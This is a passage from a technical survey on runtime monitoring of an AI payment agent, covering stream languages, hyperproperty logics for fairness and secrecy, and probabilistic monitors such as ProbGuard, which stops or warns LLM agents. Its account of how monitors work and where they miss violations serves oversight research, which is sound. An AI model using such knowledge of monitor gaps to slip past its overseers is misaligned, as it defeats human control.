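The equation takes the previous count, adds 1 if the current payment was wrongly blocked, and subtracts 1 if the payment that has just left the window was. The trigger is at 20 because 20 in 1,000 is exactly 2%, which the clause forbids. Here are four steps, assuming that 19 of the first 1,000 payments were wrongly blocked:

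| Payment | Wrongly blocked? | Was the payment leaving the window wrongly blocked? | Count | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no | none leaves | 19 | no |
| 1,001 | yes | no | 20 | yes |
| 1,002 | yes | yes | 20 | yes |
| 1,003 | no | yes | 19 | no |

No payment leaves the window until payment 1,001 arrives. An alarm before then is still justified, because 20 wrongful blocks among the first 600 payments are also 20 among the first 1,000. Gorostiaga and Sánchez's *HLola* describes a version of Lola embedded in Haskell, with a ready-made stream for the mean of the last k values. That shortens clause 4 to one line, but until there are k values the stream divides by the number so far, so the rate starts at 100% if the first payment is a wrongful block.

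The past-time operators of LTL are stream equations too. "An approval has occurred" is

once = approved ∨ once[−1, false],

which is the one-bit rule for P from the section on LTL. Clause 1 therefore needs only this equation and a trigger on released ∧ ¬once.

### Late reviews

The hardest part of clause 4 is determining the input *wrong*, because its value depends on a later review. The monitor therefore needs to receive the block, a signal that its review has finished, and the result. It also needs a rule for blocks that nobody reviews. If staff review a block only when the customer complains, and all other blocks count as correct, the rate will look too low.

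How late the results come depends on the company's review process. Suppose the service handles 10,000 payments a day and a review usually takes two or three days. The last 1,000 payments cover about two and a half hours, so staff will have reviewed almost none of the blocks among them. A monitor that treats unreviewed blocks as correct would report a rate near zero, even if many of those blocks were wrong.

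The company could instead hold each payment's record for three days and then send it to the monitor with its final label. The code that prepares the log has to match each review to its payment, because offsets in Lola are fixed numbers and an equation can't go back to whichever payment a review concerns. The resulting verdict is correct, but it describes the service as it was three days ago. To get an earlier indication, a second stream can count all blocks among the last 1,000 payments. Wrongful blocks can't outnumber all blocks, so clause 4 holds as long as this count is below 20. If the service normally blocks 50 payments in 1,000, most of them rightly, the count will usually be too high to show whether clause 4 holds.

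Even with perfect labels, the percentage describes these 1,000 payments and not the underlying chance of a wrongful block, which requires a confidence interval.

### Why a Boolean formula is a poor fit

Boolean past-time LTL has no numbers, but it can express clause 4 in principle, because a window of 1,000 yes-or-no values has a finite number of possible contents. A formula could list every way to choose 20 positions out of 1,000, but there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ of them. A better encoding builds up formulas c(k, n), meaning "at least k of the last n payments were wrongly blocked":

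c(k, n) = (wrong ∧ Y c(k − 1, n − 1)) ∨ Y c(k, n − 1).

The formula c(k, n) is true if either the current payment is one of the k and the other k − 1 are among the n − 1 payments before it, or those n − 1 payments already include k. The alarm condition c(20, 1000) needs almost 20,000 of these formulas, and the monitor has to store a bit for nearly all of them, whereas the Lola monitor stores 1,000 bits and a counter. Raising the limit to 3% changes one number in Lola but adds about 10,000 formulas to the LTL encoding.

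If the count has no upper limit, as in the rule that releases must never outnumber approvals, no encoding exists. In Lola, that rule takes one equation and a trigger:

```
balance = balance[-1, 0] + ite(approved, 1, 0) - ite(released, 1, 0)
trigger balance < 0
```

The numbers are essential here. As D'Angelo and colleagues note, Lola specifications that use only yes-or-no streams cannot express properties of this kind either.

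### Checking the equations before the monitor starts

Equations can refer to each other and to themselves, and some of these references cause problems. Lola detects them with a dependency graph that has one node for each stream. If the value of s at position i depends on the value of t at position i + w, the graph has an arrow from s to t with weight w. References to the past have negative weights. The graph for clause 4 has an arrow of weight −1 from *count* to itself and two arrows from *count* to *wrong*, with weights 0 and −1000.

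A cycle with total weight zero means that a value depends on itself at the same position. Suppose an engineer defines two warning levels that exclude each other:

```
amber = (count >= 15) and not red
red   = (count >= 15) and not amber
```

When the count is 17, the equations have two solutions, one with amber true and red false and the other with red true and amber false. The specification is ill-defined because it doesn't determine which one to output. The equation s = ¬s is also ill-defined, because it has no solution. Replacing *red* in the first equation with red[−1, false] gives the cycle a weight of −1, so each value follows from earlier ones.

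D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a specification has exactly one solution for every input if no closed path through its graph has total weight zero. A closed path may combine several cycles, so this condition also forbids a stream from lying on both a cycle of weight 1 and a cycle of weight −1. The condition is stricter than necessary. It rejects the equation s = s ∧ ¬s, although its only solution is that s is always false.

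Cycles with positive weight are well-defined but can use a lot of memory. "An answer comes now or later" is

later = answered ∨ later[1, false].

If the first event is not an answer, the monitor can't yet compute *later* at position 1, so it stores the equation later(1) = later(2). If the second event isn't an answer either, it adds later(2) = later(3). After a million events without an answer, it holds a million open equations, and the next answer resolves them all. If the log ends first, the monitor sets every unresolved value of *later* to false, the default the engineer chose; with a default of true, it would count the open alerts as answered.

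Bounded references to the future don't have this problem. The expression answered ∨ answered[1, false] ∨ … ∨ answered[5, false] creates no cycle, so the monitor waits for at most five events. *Synchronous and Asynchronous Stream Runtime Verification* (Sánchez, 2021) states that efficient online monitors exist if the graph has no cycle of positive weight. The engineer can then use the equations to work out how many values the monitor must store. It keeps each value for as many positions as the largest backward reference to its stream. In clause 4, this is 1,000 for *wrong* and 1 for *count*. D'Angelo and colleagues analysed specifications from the chip-design company Synopsys and found that a large majority had bounded memory. Positive cycles are also harmless when the log is finished, because a program can read it backwards and compute *later* with a single bit of memory.

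The bound limits the number of values but not their size. HLola accepts any Haskell data type, so a single value could be a table of all open payments and their requesters. With such a table, HLola could express clause 3, but the table would grow with the number of open payments, and the dependency graph does not show that growth.

### Steps, clocks and timestamps

In Lola, every stream has a value at every position. This suits a circuit, where a clock sets the pace, better than a payment service, where payments, alerts and reviews arrive at different times. Later languages handle time differently:

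| Language | When a stream has a value | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lola | at every step | equations can refer to later steps |
| Copilot | at every step | reads its inputs in chronological order, for hard real-time systems |
| RTLola | when events arrive, or at a fixed rate | sliding windows in real time |
| TeSSLa | whenever it has an event, with a timestamp | timers that create new events |

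RTLola can check the rate of wrongful blocks over the last 24 hours. The number of payments in a day has no upper limit, so a monitor that stored them all would need unbounded memory. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) describes how to avoid this by evaluating the window at fixed times and storing only running totals. For an hourly check, the monitor divides the day into 24 buckets, each with a running total of wrongful blocks and another of payments. Every hour it adds up the buckets, divides the number of wrongful blocks by the number of payments, and replaces the oldest bucket with an empty one.

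The result is exact at the evaluation times, because all payments within one hour enter and leave the window together. The method works for sums, counts, minima, maxima and averages. It doesn't work for medians, because the medians of two buckets don't determine the median of their combined values. For a rate, each bucket has to hold both totals, here wrongful blocks and payments. An hour with 1 wrongful block in 10 payments and another with 9 in 990 make 10 in 1,000, or 1%, whereas the average of the two hourly percentages is about 5.5%. Because the monitor evaluates the rate only on the hour, the rate between 10:30 one day and 10:30 the next could exceed 2% without an alarm.

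*TeSSLa* (Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues, 2018) gives every event a timestamp from a global clock. The expression last(x, y) yields the most recent earlier value of x at each event of y, which is enough to define counters and sums. TeSSLa cannot refer to the future, but its *delay* operator works as a timer. For the five-minute deadline on fraud alerts, a specification with *delay* creates an error event as soon as five minutes pass without an answer, whereas one without it could report a late answer only when the answer came.

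A synchronous language can imitate an asynchronous one by filling the gaps between events with "empty" values. With one position per millisecond, a day with 10,000 payments needs 86.4 million positions. Sánchez points out that positions are necessary only at input events and at fixed periodic times, and that this version is as efficient as the asynchronous original. He knows of no translation for timers whose durations the specification calculates during the run.

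### What can be decided about a specification

An engineer who rewrites a specification wants to know whether the new version means the same as the old one. Whether any algorithm can answer this depends on the data and operations in the specification. Convent and colleagues prove exact correspondences for two restricted versions of TeSSLa, using transducers, which are automata that produce an output for each input:

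| Version of TeSSLa | Equivalent to | Deciding whether two specifications agree |
|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no values and the order of events | deterministic finite-state transducers | polynomial time |
| the same, plus comparing time differences with constants | deterministic timed transducers | PSPACE-complete |

The polynomial bound is plausible only if it refers to the size of the transducers. A specification with n stored bits can need 2ⁿ states. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm even for comparing two formulas that make no reference to time and are built only from "and", "or" and "not".

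The full language allows unbounded data and can express every function on streams that computes its output step by step from the events so far. As a result, basic questions about its specifications are undecidable. D'Angelo and colleagues show how an integer stream can serve as a stack of bits. Doubling the number and adding 0 or 1 puts a bit on the stack, and halving it removes one. Two stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, with one for each side of the reading head, so a specification with two such streams can simulate any program, one instruction per event. No algorithm can always determine whether a trigger can ever fire, because it would solve the halting problem when applied to a trigger that fires when the simulated program halts. A general test of equivalence is also impossible, because it could determine whether a trigger is equivalent to "false", which means that it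 never fires.

A TeSSLa specification with timers can set each delay to half the previous one and so create infinitely many events within a finite time. Convent and colleagues note that detecting this is also undecidable for arbitrary delay functions. They allow such specifications anyway, because a restriction strict enough to exclude them would exclude useful ones too.

Open questions about the specification do not affect monitoring. The monitor evaluates clause 4 on the next payment with two additions and a comparison.

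### Monitors on a chip

Static memory bounds make it possible to build a monitor as a circuit. Baumeister and colleagues translate RTLola specifications into configurations for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can set after manufacture. They tested a drone monitor on data from a flight simulator and a network monitor on a replayed log from a cyber-defence competition.

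| | Drone | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per event | 4.28 microseconds | 3.2 microseconds |
| Power while processing | 1.62 W | 1.57 W |
| Power when idle | 0.121 W | 0.120 W |
| Look-up tables (small logic units) | 3,685 | 1,533 |

The board has 17,600 look-up tables, so the larger monitor uses about a fifth of them. A third test compared a circuit that evaluates independent streams in parallel with one that evaluates them one after another. With up to 512 independent checks on each command, the sequential circuit took 43.83 microseconds and the parallel circuit took at most 3.77 microseconds, the shortest time the test equipment could measure.

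The tests show that the approach is fast enough and uses few enough resources for a drone, but the specifications were simplified and the prototype could not handle floating-point numbers. If events keep arriving faster than the circuit can process them, its input queue can fill up and events can be lost. An assurance case that relies on such a monitor therefore needs evidence about the maximum event rate. A payment service that handles 10,000 payments a day doesn't need special hardware.

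### Certifying a monitor for aircraft

In aviation, a monitor can allow the use of a component too complex to certify in the usual way, such as a neural network. If the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, the system switches to a simpler recovery function. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues point out in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that most of the certification burden then falls on the monitor and the switching logic. The monitor must meet the highest assurance level that the supervised function requires. The software standard DO-178C sets objectives for planning, specification, development and verification at four levels, based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, from minor to catastrophic.

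Torens and colleagues assess RTLola against these objectives, using a collision-avoidance system as their example. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, but a broadcast can be wrong or forged, so the system may steer automatically only on positions that a second sensor has confirmed. The requirements are numerical. For example, the two sources must agree on altitude to within 200 feet, and the monitor must repeat the confirmation every ten seconds. Such conditions translate almost directly into stream equations, which helps with traceability, the duty to link each requirement to the code that implements it. They also developed a new compiler for RTLola with certification in mind. Their assessment supports the claim that the language fits the process, but it is weaker evidence than a certificate from an aviation authority, especially as some of them also develop RTLola.

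### When the specification is wrong

Stream specifications have variables, arithmetic and conditionals, as programs do, and can contain the same kinds of mistakes, as two published examples show. D'Angelo and colleagues formalize the rule that the number of a's must never be less than the number of b's. Their trigger fires when the number of a's minus the number of b's is zero or less, so it raises an alarm when the numbers are equal, which the rule allows. Baumeister and colleagues describe a network monitor that adds up the data sent to a server. As printed, their equation counts zero for packets sent to the server and the full length for all others, so the monitor would miss a flood of data to the server.

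Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, argue that hand-written monitoring code is more error-prone and harder to maintain than a specification. A specification is also shorter, and tools can analyse it before it runs. For example, RTLola's tools calculate memory bounds. One RTLola compiler also produces Rust code with annotations for the verification tool Viper, which checks that the code matches the specification.

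RTLola's type rules also catch some mistakes. A stream with a fixed rate may not read a stream of irregular events directly, because the event stream might have no new value at that moment. The engineer has to request the most recent value explicitly. But the rules accept an output that depends on two event streams, and RTLola computes it only when both receive a value at the same time. If such an output compares the agent's record of the exposure with the ledger, and the two inputs never arrive together, RTLola never makes the comparison and the monitor never raises an alarm.

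These checks are a good reason to prefer a stream language to handwritten code, but none of them would have caught the two published mistakes. Both specifications are well-defined, and a verified compiler would reproduce their errors. *SoK* makes the same point about automated provers, whose guarantee applies to the formula, not to the sentence it was meant to formalize. Testing with short handwritten logs, which is also useful for MFOTL formulas, is more effective here. A log with one a and one b exposes the first mistake, and a single packet sent to the server exposes the second. The test log for clause 4 has to be longer, because writing −999 instead of −1000 shortens the window by one payment and makes no difference until payment 1,000.

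## Logics that compare several executions

Under Clause 5, two customers who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. Suppose the service also handles refunds, and each trace records one request and the decision on it.

| Trace | Amount | Age of account | Sex | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | €80 | 3 years | female | refused |
| t₂ | €80 | 3 years | male | approved |

Neither trace violates the clause on its own. A service that refuses everyone could produce t₁, one that approves everyone could produce t₂, and both would treat women and men alike. Only a service that produces both traces breaks the clause. A formula about single traces would have to accept t₁ and t₂ separately, so it would also accept a service that produces both. More expressive single-trace languages have the same limit. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes this for an extension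 of LTL that captures every regular property of single traces.

### HyperLTL

A property of single traces is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. Clause 5 is the hyperproperty that contains every set of traces that has no pair like t₁ and t₂.

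HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, adds variables for whole traces to LTL. A formula starts with quantifiers over traces, followed by an LTL formula whose predicates each name a trace:

φ ::= ∀π. φ | ∃π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a(π) | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

- ∀π. φ is true if φ is true whichever of the system's traces π stands for, and ∃π. φ if φ is true for at least one of them.
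- a(π) is true if the predicate a is true at the current position of π.
- X and U work as in LTL but move along all the traces together, one position at a time.

An equation such as decision(π) = decision(π′) is short for a list of conditions, one for each predicate that describes the decision.

Because the traces advance in step, a harmless difference in timing can look like a violation. If the agent looks up one customer's record twice and another's once, the two decisions appear at different positions in their traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) also uses a logic that can ignore repeated values when comparing two traces.

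### Three claims

Clause 5 needs the operator "weak until". φ W ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. If *data* covers everything in the request except the protected attribute, clause 5 becomes

∀π ∀π′. (decision(π) = decision(π′)) W (data(π) ≠ data(π′)).

For any two traces, the decisions must agree for as long as the data have agreed. A monitor could never detect a violation of the more obvious formula G(data(π) = data(π′)) → G(decision(π) = decision(π′)), because even after the decisions differ, the data could still differ at a later position, which would make the formula true.

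The second claim is that the agent's e-mails to customers reveal nothing about a confidential file of fraud rules. This is a case of non-interference, which requires that secrets have no effect on public output. One version is

∀π ∃π′. G(empty(π′) ∧ input(π) = input(π′) ∧ mail(π) = mail(π′)),

where *input* covers only public inputs. For every execution, there must be another with an empty file and the same e-mails. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, give a similar formula for a messaging app with a secret address book. A stricter version, observational determinism, has the same form as clause 5:

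∀π ∀π′. (mail(π) = mail(π′)) W (input(π) ≠ input(π′)).

This version also forbids harmless randomness. A language model that words the same message differently each time violates it without leaking anything.

The third claim concerns a classifier that labels scanned invoices as genuine or suspicious. A slightly brighter scan should get the same label:

∀π ∀π′. (label(π) = label(π′)) W ¬close(π, π′).

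HyperLTL has no numbers, so *close* stands for a long formula over the bits of the two scans. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, state the requirement directly with distances. A classifier D is robust for inputs x and x′ if

dist(x, x′) ≤ ε implies dist(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

The same condition covers individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people with similar features. Clause 5 is the special case in which the distance ignores the protected attribute and ε is zero.

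With a larger ε, the claim can be false for a sensible service. If the service approves refunds below €100 and refuses the rest, requests for €99.99 and €100.01 get different decisions. Gupta and colleagues therefore also define a runtime version, which covers only the inputs that the classifier has received. This version is a property of one long log, so a first-order language such as MFOTL can express it for exact matches, by requiring that no decision in the log differ from an earlier one on the same data. The runtime version is weaker than clause 5, which also covers customers who have not yet made a request.

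### What recorded traces can settle

Traces t₁ and t₂ refute clause 5 permanently, because no further trace can remove them from the set. The refutation assumes that the log contains everything the agent used. If the agent also considered earlier refunds and the log leaves them out, the two customers may have differed legitimately. Both traces must also come from the same system, so the company should not compare decisions from before and after it replaced the agent's model.

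No finite set of traces can confirm the clause as long as new traces of any kind may follow, because a pair that violates it could always arrive next. The monitor's verdict therefore remains inconclusive even after a million fair decisions. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove the same limit for every formula whose only quantifiers are "for all", unless its LTL part is always true.

Claims of the form "for every trace there is another" are harder still. Suppose the monitor has seen an e-mail written with the full file and no matching execution with an empty file. This is not a violation, because the match may come tomorrow. If every execution so far has a match, tomorrow's may lack one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) gives an exact condition for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′. G F, where F here relates the current states of the two traces. They are not monitorable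 if and only if F is both

- serial, which means that every state has some possible partner, and
- non-reflexive, which means that some state cannot be its own partner.

A trace containing a state with no possible partner would refute the claim. If every state could be its own partner, every trace would match itself and the claim would always be true. Neither case applies to the e-mail formula, because every state has a possible partner with an empty file, and a state with a full file cannot be its own partner.

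If the company fixes the number of traces in advance, the monitor can reach a verdict, but only about those traces. Another option is to use knowledge of the system. Chalupa and colleagues add generators, functions that construct the traces the monitor would otherwise have to wait for. Suppose that, when the file is empty, the service sends only messages from a list of 40 templates. A generator can produce all 40 for a given request. If none matches the e-mail the customer received, the claim is false. A match is less conclusive, because the generator may produce e-mails the service would never send. For an agent that writes free text, a generator that covers every possible e-mail would match almost anything.

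### Comparing each new trace with the old ones

The basic algorithm for a formula with two "for all" quantifiers turns the formula's LTL part into a state machine that reads two traces side by side. The monitor runs one copy of this machine for each pair of traces. When a new trace begins, the monitor pairs it with all the stored ones. If any copy detects a violation, the monitor returns that copy's pair of traces as evidence. A thousand traces form 499,500 pairs, even if the monitor checks each pair in only one order. A formula with k quantifiers can require nᵏ combinations of n traces.

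Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce this work in three ways. The first is to analyse the formula before monitoring starts. Each check took less than a second in their tests. If the formula is symmetric, the order of the two traces doesn't matter, which halves the number of comparisons. If it is reflexive, no trace needs to be compared with itself. If it is also transitive, the monitor can compare every new trace with a single reference trace. "All customers get the same decision" is transitive, but clause 5 is not. For example, Ana and Carl may have identical data but different decisions, which violates clause 5. If Ben's data differs from theirs, comparing each of them only with Ben would miss the violation.

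The second method discards traces that add no new requirement. If two customers have the same data and the same decision, the monitor keeps only one of their traces. In a test on 100,000 random traces, this removed most of them when the formula placed strict requirements on the system.

The third method stores the traces in a tree. Traces with the same beginning share a path, so the monitor processes that beginning only once. The table compares two versions of the tool RVHyper on simulated circuits. The newer version adds the tree.

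| Circuit | Traces | Copies of the machine, before | After | Time before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 14.9 s | 0.50 s |
| XOR | 1,000 | 499,500 | 127 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Counter | 1,636 | 1,659,446 | 2 | 28.7 s | 0.37 s |
| Multiplexer, second version | 82 | 3,704 | 1,913 | 0.14 s | 0.03 s |

These tests checked whether one input of a circuit influences an output, which is clause 5 with a wire in place of the protected attribute. But the savings depend on how much the traces overlap. They were much smaller for the second multiplexer, and customer records overlap less than the signals of a small circuit. For clause 5, the monitor has to remember the decision for every combination of data it has seen, although it can look up an exact match in a table without searching through all of them.

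To compare executions whose inputs are similar but unequal, a monitor must search the stored inputs for neighbours. Comparing a new input with n stored inputs of d features each takes time proportional to d · n, and n grows with every request. Gupta and colleagues tested several faster searches, including the k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the space of inputs in half. Its search time grows roughly with n^(1 − 1/d), plus the time to list the neighbours found. For a million stored inputs, n^(1 − 1/d) is 1,000 with two features but about 500,000 with twenty, so the advantage over checking every stored input almost disappears.

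Rebuilding a k-d tree for every new input would be slow, so the monitor puts new inputs in a small buffer, searches the buffer directly and rebuilds the tree only when the buffer is full. Another method divides the range of each feature into intervals of width ε. A binary decision diagram records which combinations of intervals have occurred, and the monitor computes exact distances only for inputs in the same or adjacent intervals. On a dataset of 10.5 million entries, this was the fastest method when there were few features and ε was large. On the smaller standard benchmarks, simply comparing each new input with every stored input was fastest.

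In these benchmarks, models trained for robustness or fairness had fewer violations than ordinary ones, but the monitors still found violations in all but a few of the fairness tests, so monitoring is worthwhile even after careful training. Monitoring fairness between groups takes much less storage, because the monitors can keep summary statistics instead of every decision.

### Running the system twice

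The company may wait a long time for two customers with identical data. It can instead run the agent a second time on the same request with only the customer's sex changed, and compare the two decisions. The monitor then stores only one pair of traces at a time and checks every request, including those from customers whose data match nobody else's.

Secure multi-execution applies the same idea to secrets by running a program several times and replacing secret inputs with default values in some of the runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues cite it as an example of monitoring traces in parallel. In the fraud-rules example, the second run gets an empty file instead of the rules. If the service sends customers only the e-mail from that run, the e-mail cannot reveal the rules, so the method can enforce non-interference as well as detect violations. The second run also supplies a candidate for the matching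 trace that the "for every trace there is another" formula requires. If the agent is deterministic and the two e-mails differ, no match exists and the claim is false.

A second run is only possible under certain conditions:

- It must have no side effects. The agent must not pay the refund twice, so its payment tool needs a test mode.
- Everything else must stay the same, including the model, the agent's memory and the records it reads.
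- The company must be able to change the input consistently. If it changes the field for sex but leaves "Mrs" in the customer's message, the second request is contradictory and the agent can still infer the original value.

If the agent makes random choices, two runs can differ even on identical inputs. Fixing the random seed removes some of this variation. Without a fixed seed, a single difference between runs does not show that the protected attribute caused it, so the company has to compare probabilities over many runs.

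### What an observer can know

Secrecy can also be stated in terms of knowledge. Bollig adds an operator K to LTL. K φ is true at a position if φ is true there in every execution of the system that looks the same to the observer up to that point. An event s is opaque if

G ¬K P s,

which means that the observer never knows that s has happened.

Suppose a customer gets a status message every day while a refund is pending, and s is the start of a fraud investigation. If the messages continue unchanged, every execution with an investigation looks the same to the customer as one without, so s is opaque. If the service skips the message on the day an investigation starts and on no other day, a customer who notices each day passing can infer the investigation from the gap. Bollig also describes a version in which observers don't notice steps without visible events, so the customer couldn't make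 that inference.

Opacity allows the customer to know that no investigation has happened. For attributes such as sex or health, Bollig describes a two-sided version in which the observer can learn neither that s has happened nor that it has not:

G ¬(K P s ∨ K ¬P s).

Opacity requires that for every execution containing s, there is one without s that looks the same to an observer, so it is another claim of the form "for every trace there is another". Checking it requires a model of the system. If the model is a finite automaton, deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete. For formulas that nest knowledge operators freely ("the customer knows that the supplier knows …"), the problem is still decidable, but its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

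A monitor can use the same model while the service runs. It keeps a belief set, which contains all the states the system could be in given what the observer has seen, and raises an alarm when s has happened in all of them. If the service skips its message on the day an investigation starts, the belief set contains only states without an investigation until the first missed message, and only states with an investigation afterwards. If the messages continue unchanged, the belief set contains both kinds of state, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

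Without a model, the monitor would have to treat every sequence of events as possible. There would then always be a lookalike without s, so the monitor would never raise an alarm, however obvious the leak. The company has no model of its AI agent, but it can write one for the status messages if a simple program sends them by fixed rules.

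## Probabilistic temporal logics evaluated on a model of the system

Clause 6 limits the chance that a payment ends in a wrongful release to 1 in 10,000, but a log records events but not their probabilities. Probabilistic temporal logics therefore evaluate the claim on a model that gives each possible execution a probability. The monitor uses the log to update this model, or uses the model to predict how the current execution will continue.

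### Markov chains and PCTL

A Markov chain consists of states and a probability for each transition between them. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the present one, not on how the system got there. Suppose each attempt to process a payment has three possible outcomes:

| Transition from "attempt" | Probability |
|---|---|
| to "done" (the payment ends correctly) | 0.95 |
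| back to "attempt" (the agent tries again) | 0.0499 |
| to "wrongful" (a wrongful release) | 0.0001 |

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes such chains. Its main operator has the form P≤p[ψ], where ψ is a temporal formula such as F φ or φ U ψ, with or without a limit on the number of steps. Clause 6 becomes

P≤0.0001[F wrongful].

The formula P<=0.0001[F wrongful] is true in a state if the probability of reaching a "wrongful" state from there is at most 0.0001. The query P=?[F wrongful] returns that probability.

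Let x be the chance that a payment ends wrongfully. Either the present attempt ends wrongfully, or the agent tries again and faces the same chance x, so

x = 0.0001 + 0.0499x, which gives x = 0.0001/0.9501 ≈ 0.000105.

That is about 1.05 in 10,000, so clause 6 is false, although each attempt on its own meets the limit. With this many retries, clause 6 would hold only if the chance per attempt were at most 0.95 in 10,000. A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM solves them together.

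No single trace contradicts clause 6, because a service that satisfies it still has a positive probability of producing a wrongful release, or even three in a row. The formula is true or false of the chain, so a verdict on it is reliable for the service only to the extent that the chain matches the service.

Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) applies the same idea to chains in continuous time, where the system stays in each state for a random period. With time in minutes, P≥0.99[F[0,5] answered] requires the service to answer a fraud alert within five minutes with at least 99% probability. If the service answers an open alert at an average rate of one per minute, the probability is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%, and the formula is true. This calculation assumes that an alert that has already waited four minutes is as likely to be answered in the next minute as a new one, which is doubtful if the only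 person on duty is away.

Probabilistic versions of STL attach a probability to a predicate about an uncertain signal. For example, a formula can require that at every hourly reading, the exposure is below €50,000 with a probability of at least 95%. The probability that the exposure is below the limit at all 24 readings in a day can be much lower. If the readings were independent, it could be as low as 29%.

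### Updating the model while the service runs

A monitor for clause 6 repeats four steps:

1. It maps each new event to a state of the chain.
2. It adds the transition to its counts.
3. It estimates each transition probability by dividing the transition's count by the number of times the service has left that state.
4. It evaluates the formula again with the new estimates.

The last step can be slow for a large chain, but engineers can do most of the work in advance. If each attempt has probability w of a wrongful release and probability r of a retry, the probability that a payment is eventually released wrongfully is w/(1 − r). Some model checkers can derive such an expression for a whole chain with the probabilities as variables, so the monitor only has to insert the latest estimates. If retries rise to 10% of attempts and w stays the same, the result is 1.11 in 10,000. The expression can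 become very long for large chains, and it is valid only for the transitions the engineers knew about. If the agent can release payments by a new route, the engineers need to derive a new expression.

Suppose the company has recorded 100,000 attempts, with 4,990 retries and 10 wrongful releases. These counts give the estimates in the table, so the monitor would output false. But with only ten wrongful releases, a 95% confidence interval for the chance per payment runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 in 10,000, so the verdict should be inconclusive. Telling 1.05 in 10,000 apart from 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 million attempts, or four years at 10,000 payments a day. If the company replaces the agent's model during those years, the earlier counts will be for a different agent.

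More data does not correct a wrong choice of states. Suppose a retry ends in a wrongful release with probability 0.002. A chain with a separate state for retries gives a payment a chance of 2 in 10,000 on its first attempt and 21 in 10,000 on a retry. A chain with a single state for all attempts gives 2 in 10,000 in both cases. The average over all payments is still correct, and so is the verdict on clause 6. But a monitor that uses the single-state chain to decide whether to hold back a retry underestimates the risk by a factor of about ten.

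### Predicting violations by an AI agent

Holding back a risky payment requires a predictive monitor, which estimates from the current state how likely a violation is, either at any later time or within the next few steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for language-model agents.

One example in ProbGuard is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses the predicates "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed", and each possible combination of their truth values is a state. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. Of the 184 recorded transitions from the state with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, 31 (about 17%) led to the stove being on. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up P=?[G ¬unsafe], the probability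 of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The chain doesn't change during monitoring, so ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance. This reduces the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50 for chains with up to 32 states.

The state in the stove example doesn't record how long the agent has been away, so ProbGuard gives an agent that has been away for one minute the same chance of exceeding ten minutes as one that has been away for nine. For traffic rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a countdown to the chain, so that each state also records how many steps remain for the required response. As printed, their countdown accepts a response one step after the deadline, an error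 that testing it on a short handwritten log would reveal.

They tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent that used gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
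| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The lowest unsafe rate was 2.6%, but in at least 87% of the runs behind that figure, the agent neither did anything unsafe nor finished its task. Warnings worked better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.3 kept about as many completed tasks but left twice as many unsafe runs as warnings did. However, a warning is only text in the prompt, so the agent can ignore it.

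Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose controller contains no language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, up to 15.8 seconds ahead, though three of the warnings came less than a second ahead. The longest warning in the study, 38.7 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that setting, so the longer warning is not evidence of better prediction.

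These thresholds are far from the 99.99% chance of avoiding a wrongful release that clause 6 requires. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculated that keeping the error of the predicted probability within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving chains and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household ones. An error of 0.1 is a thousand times the 0.0001 chance of a wrongful release that clause 6 allows. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes the chosen states are adequate.

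Loops add to the difficulty because they amplify small errors in the probabilities. Suppose a state repeats with probability 0.999, ends well with probability 0.0009 and ends badly with probability 0.0001. The chance of a bad end is then 10%. If the probability of ending badly is really 0.0002 and the state repeats with probability 0.9989, the chance is 18%. The driving chains contain states that repeat more than 99.9% of the time.

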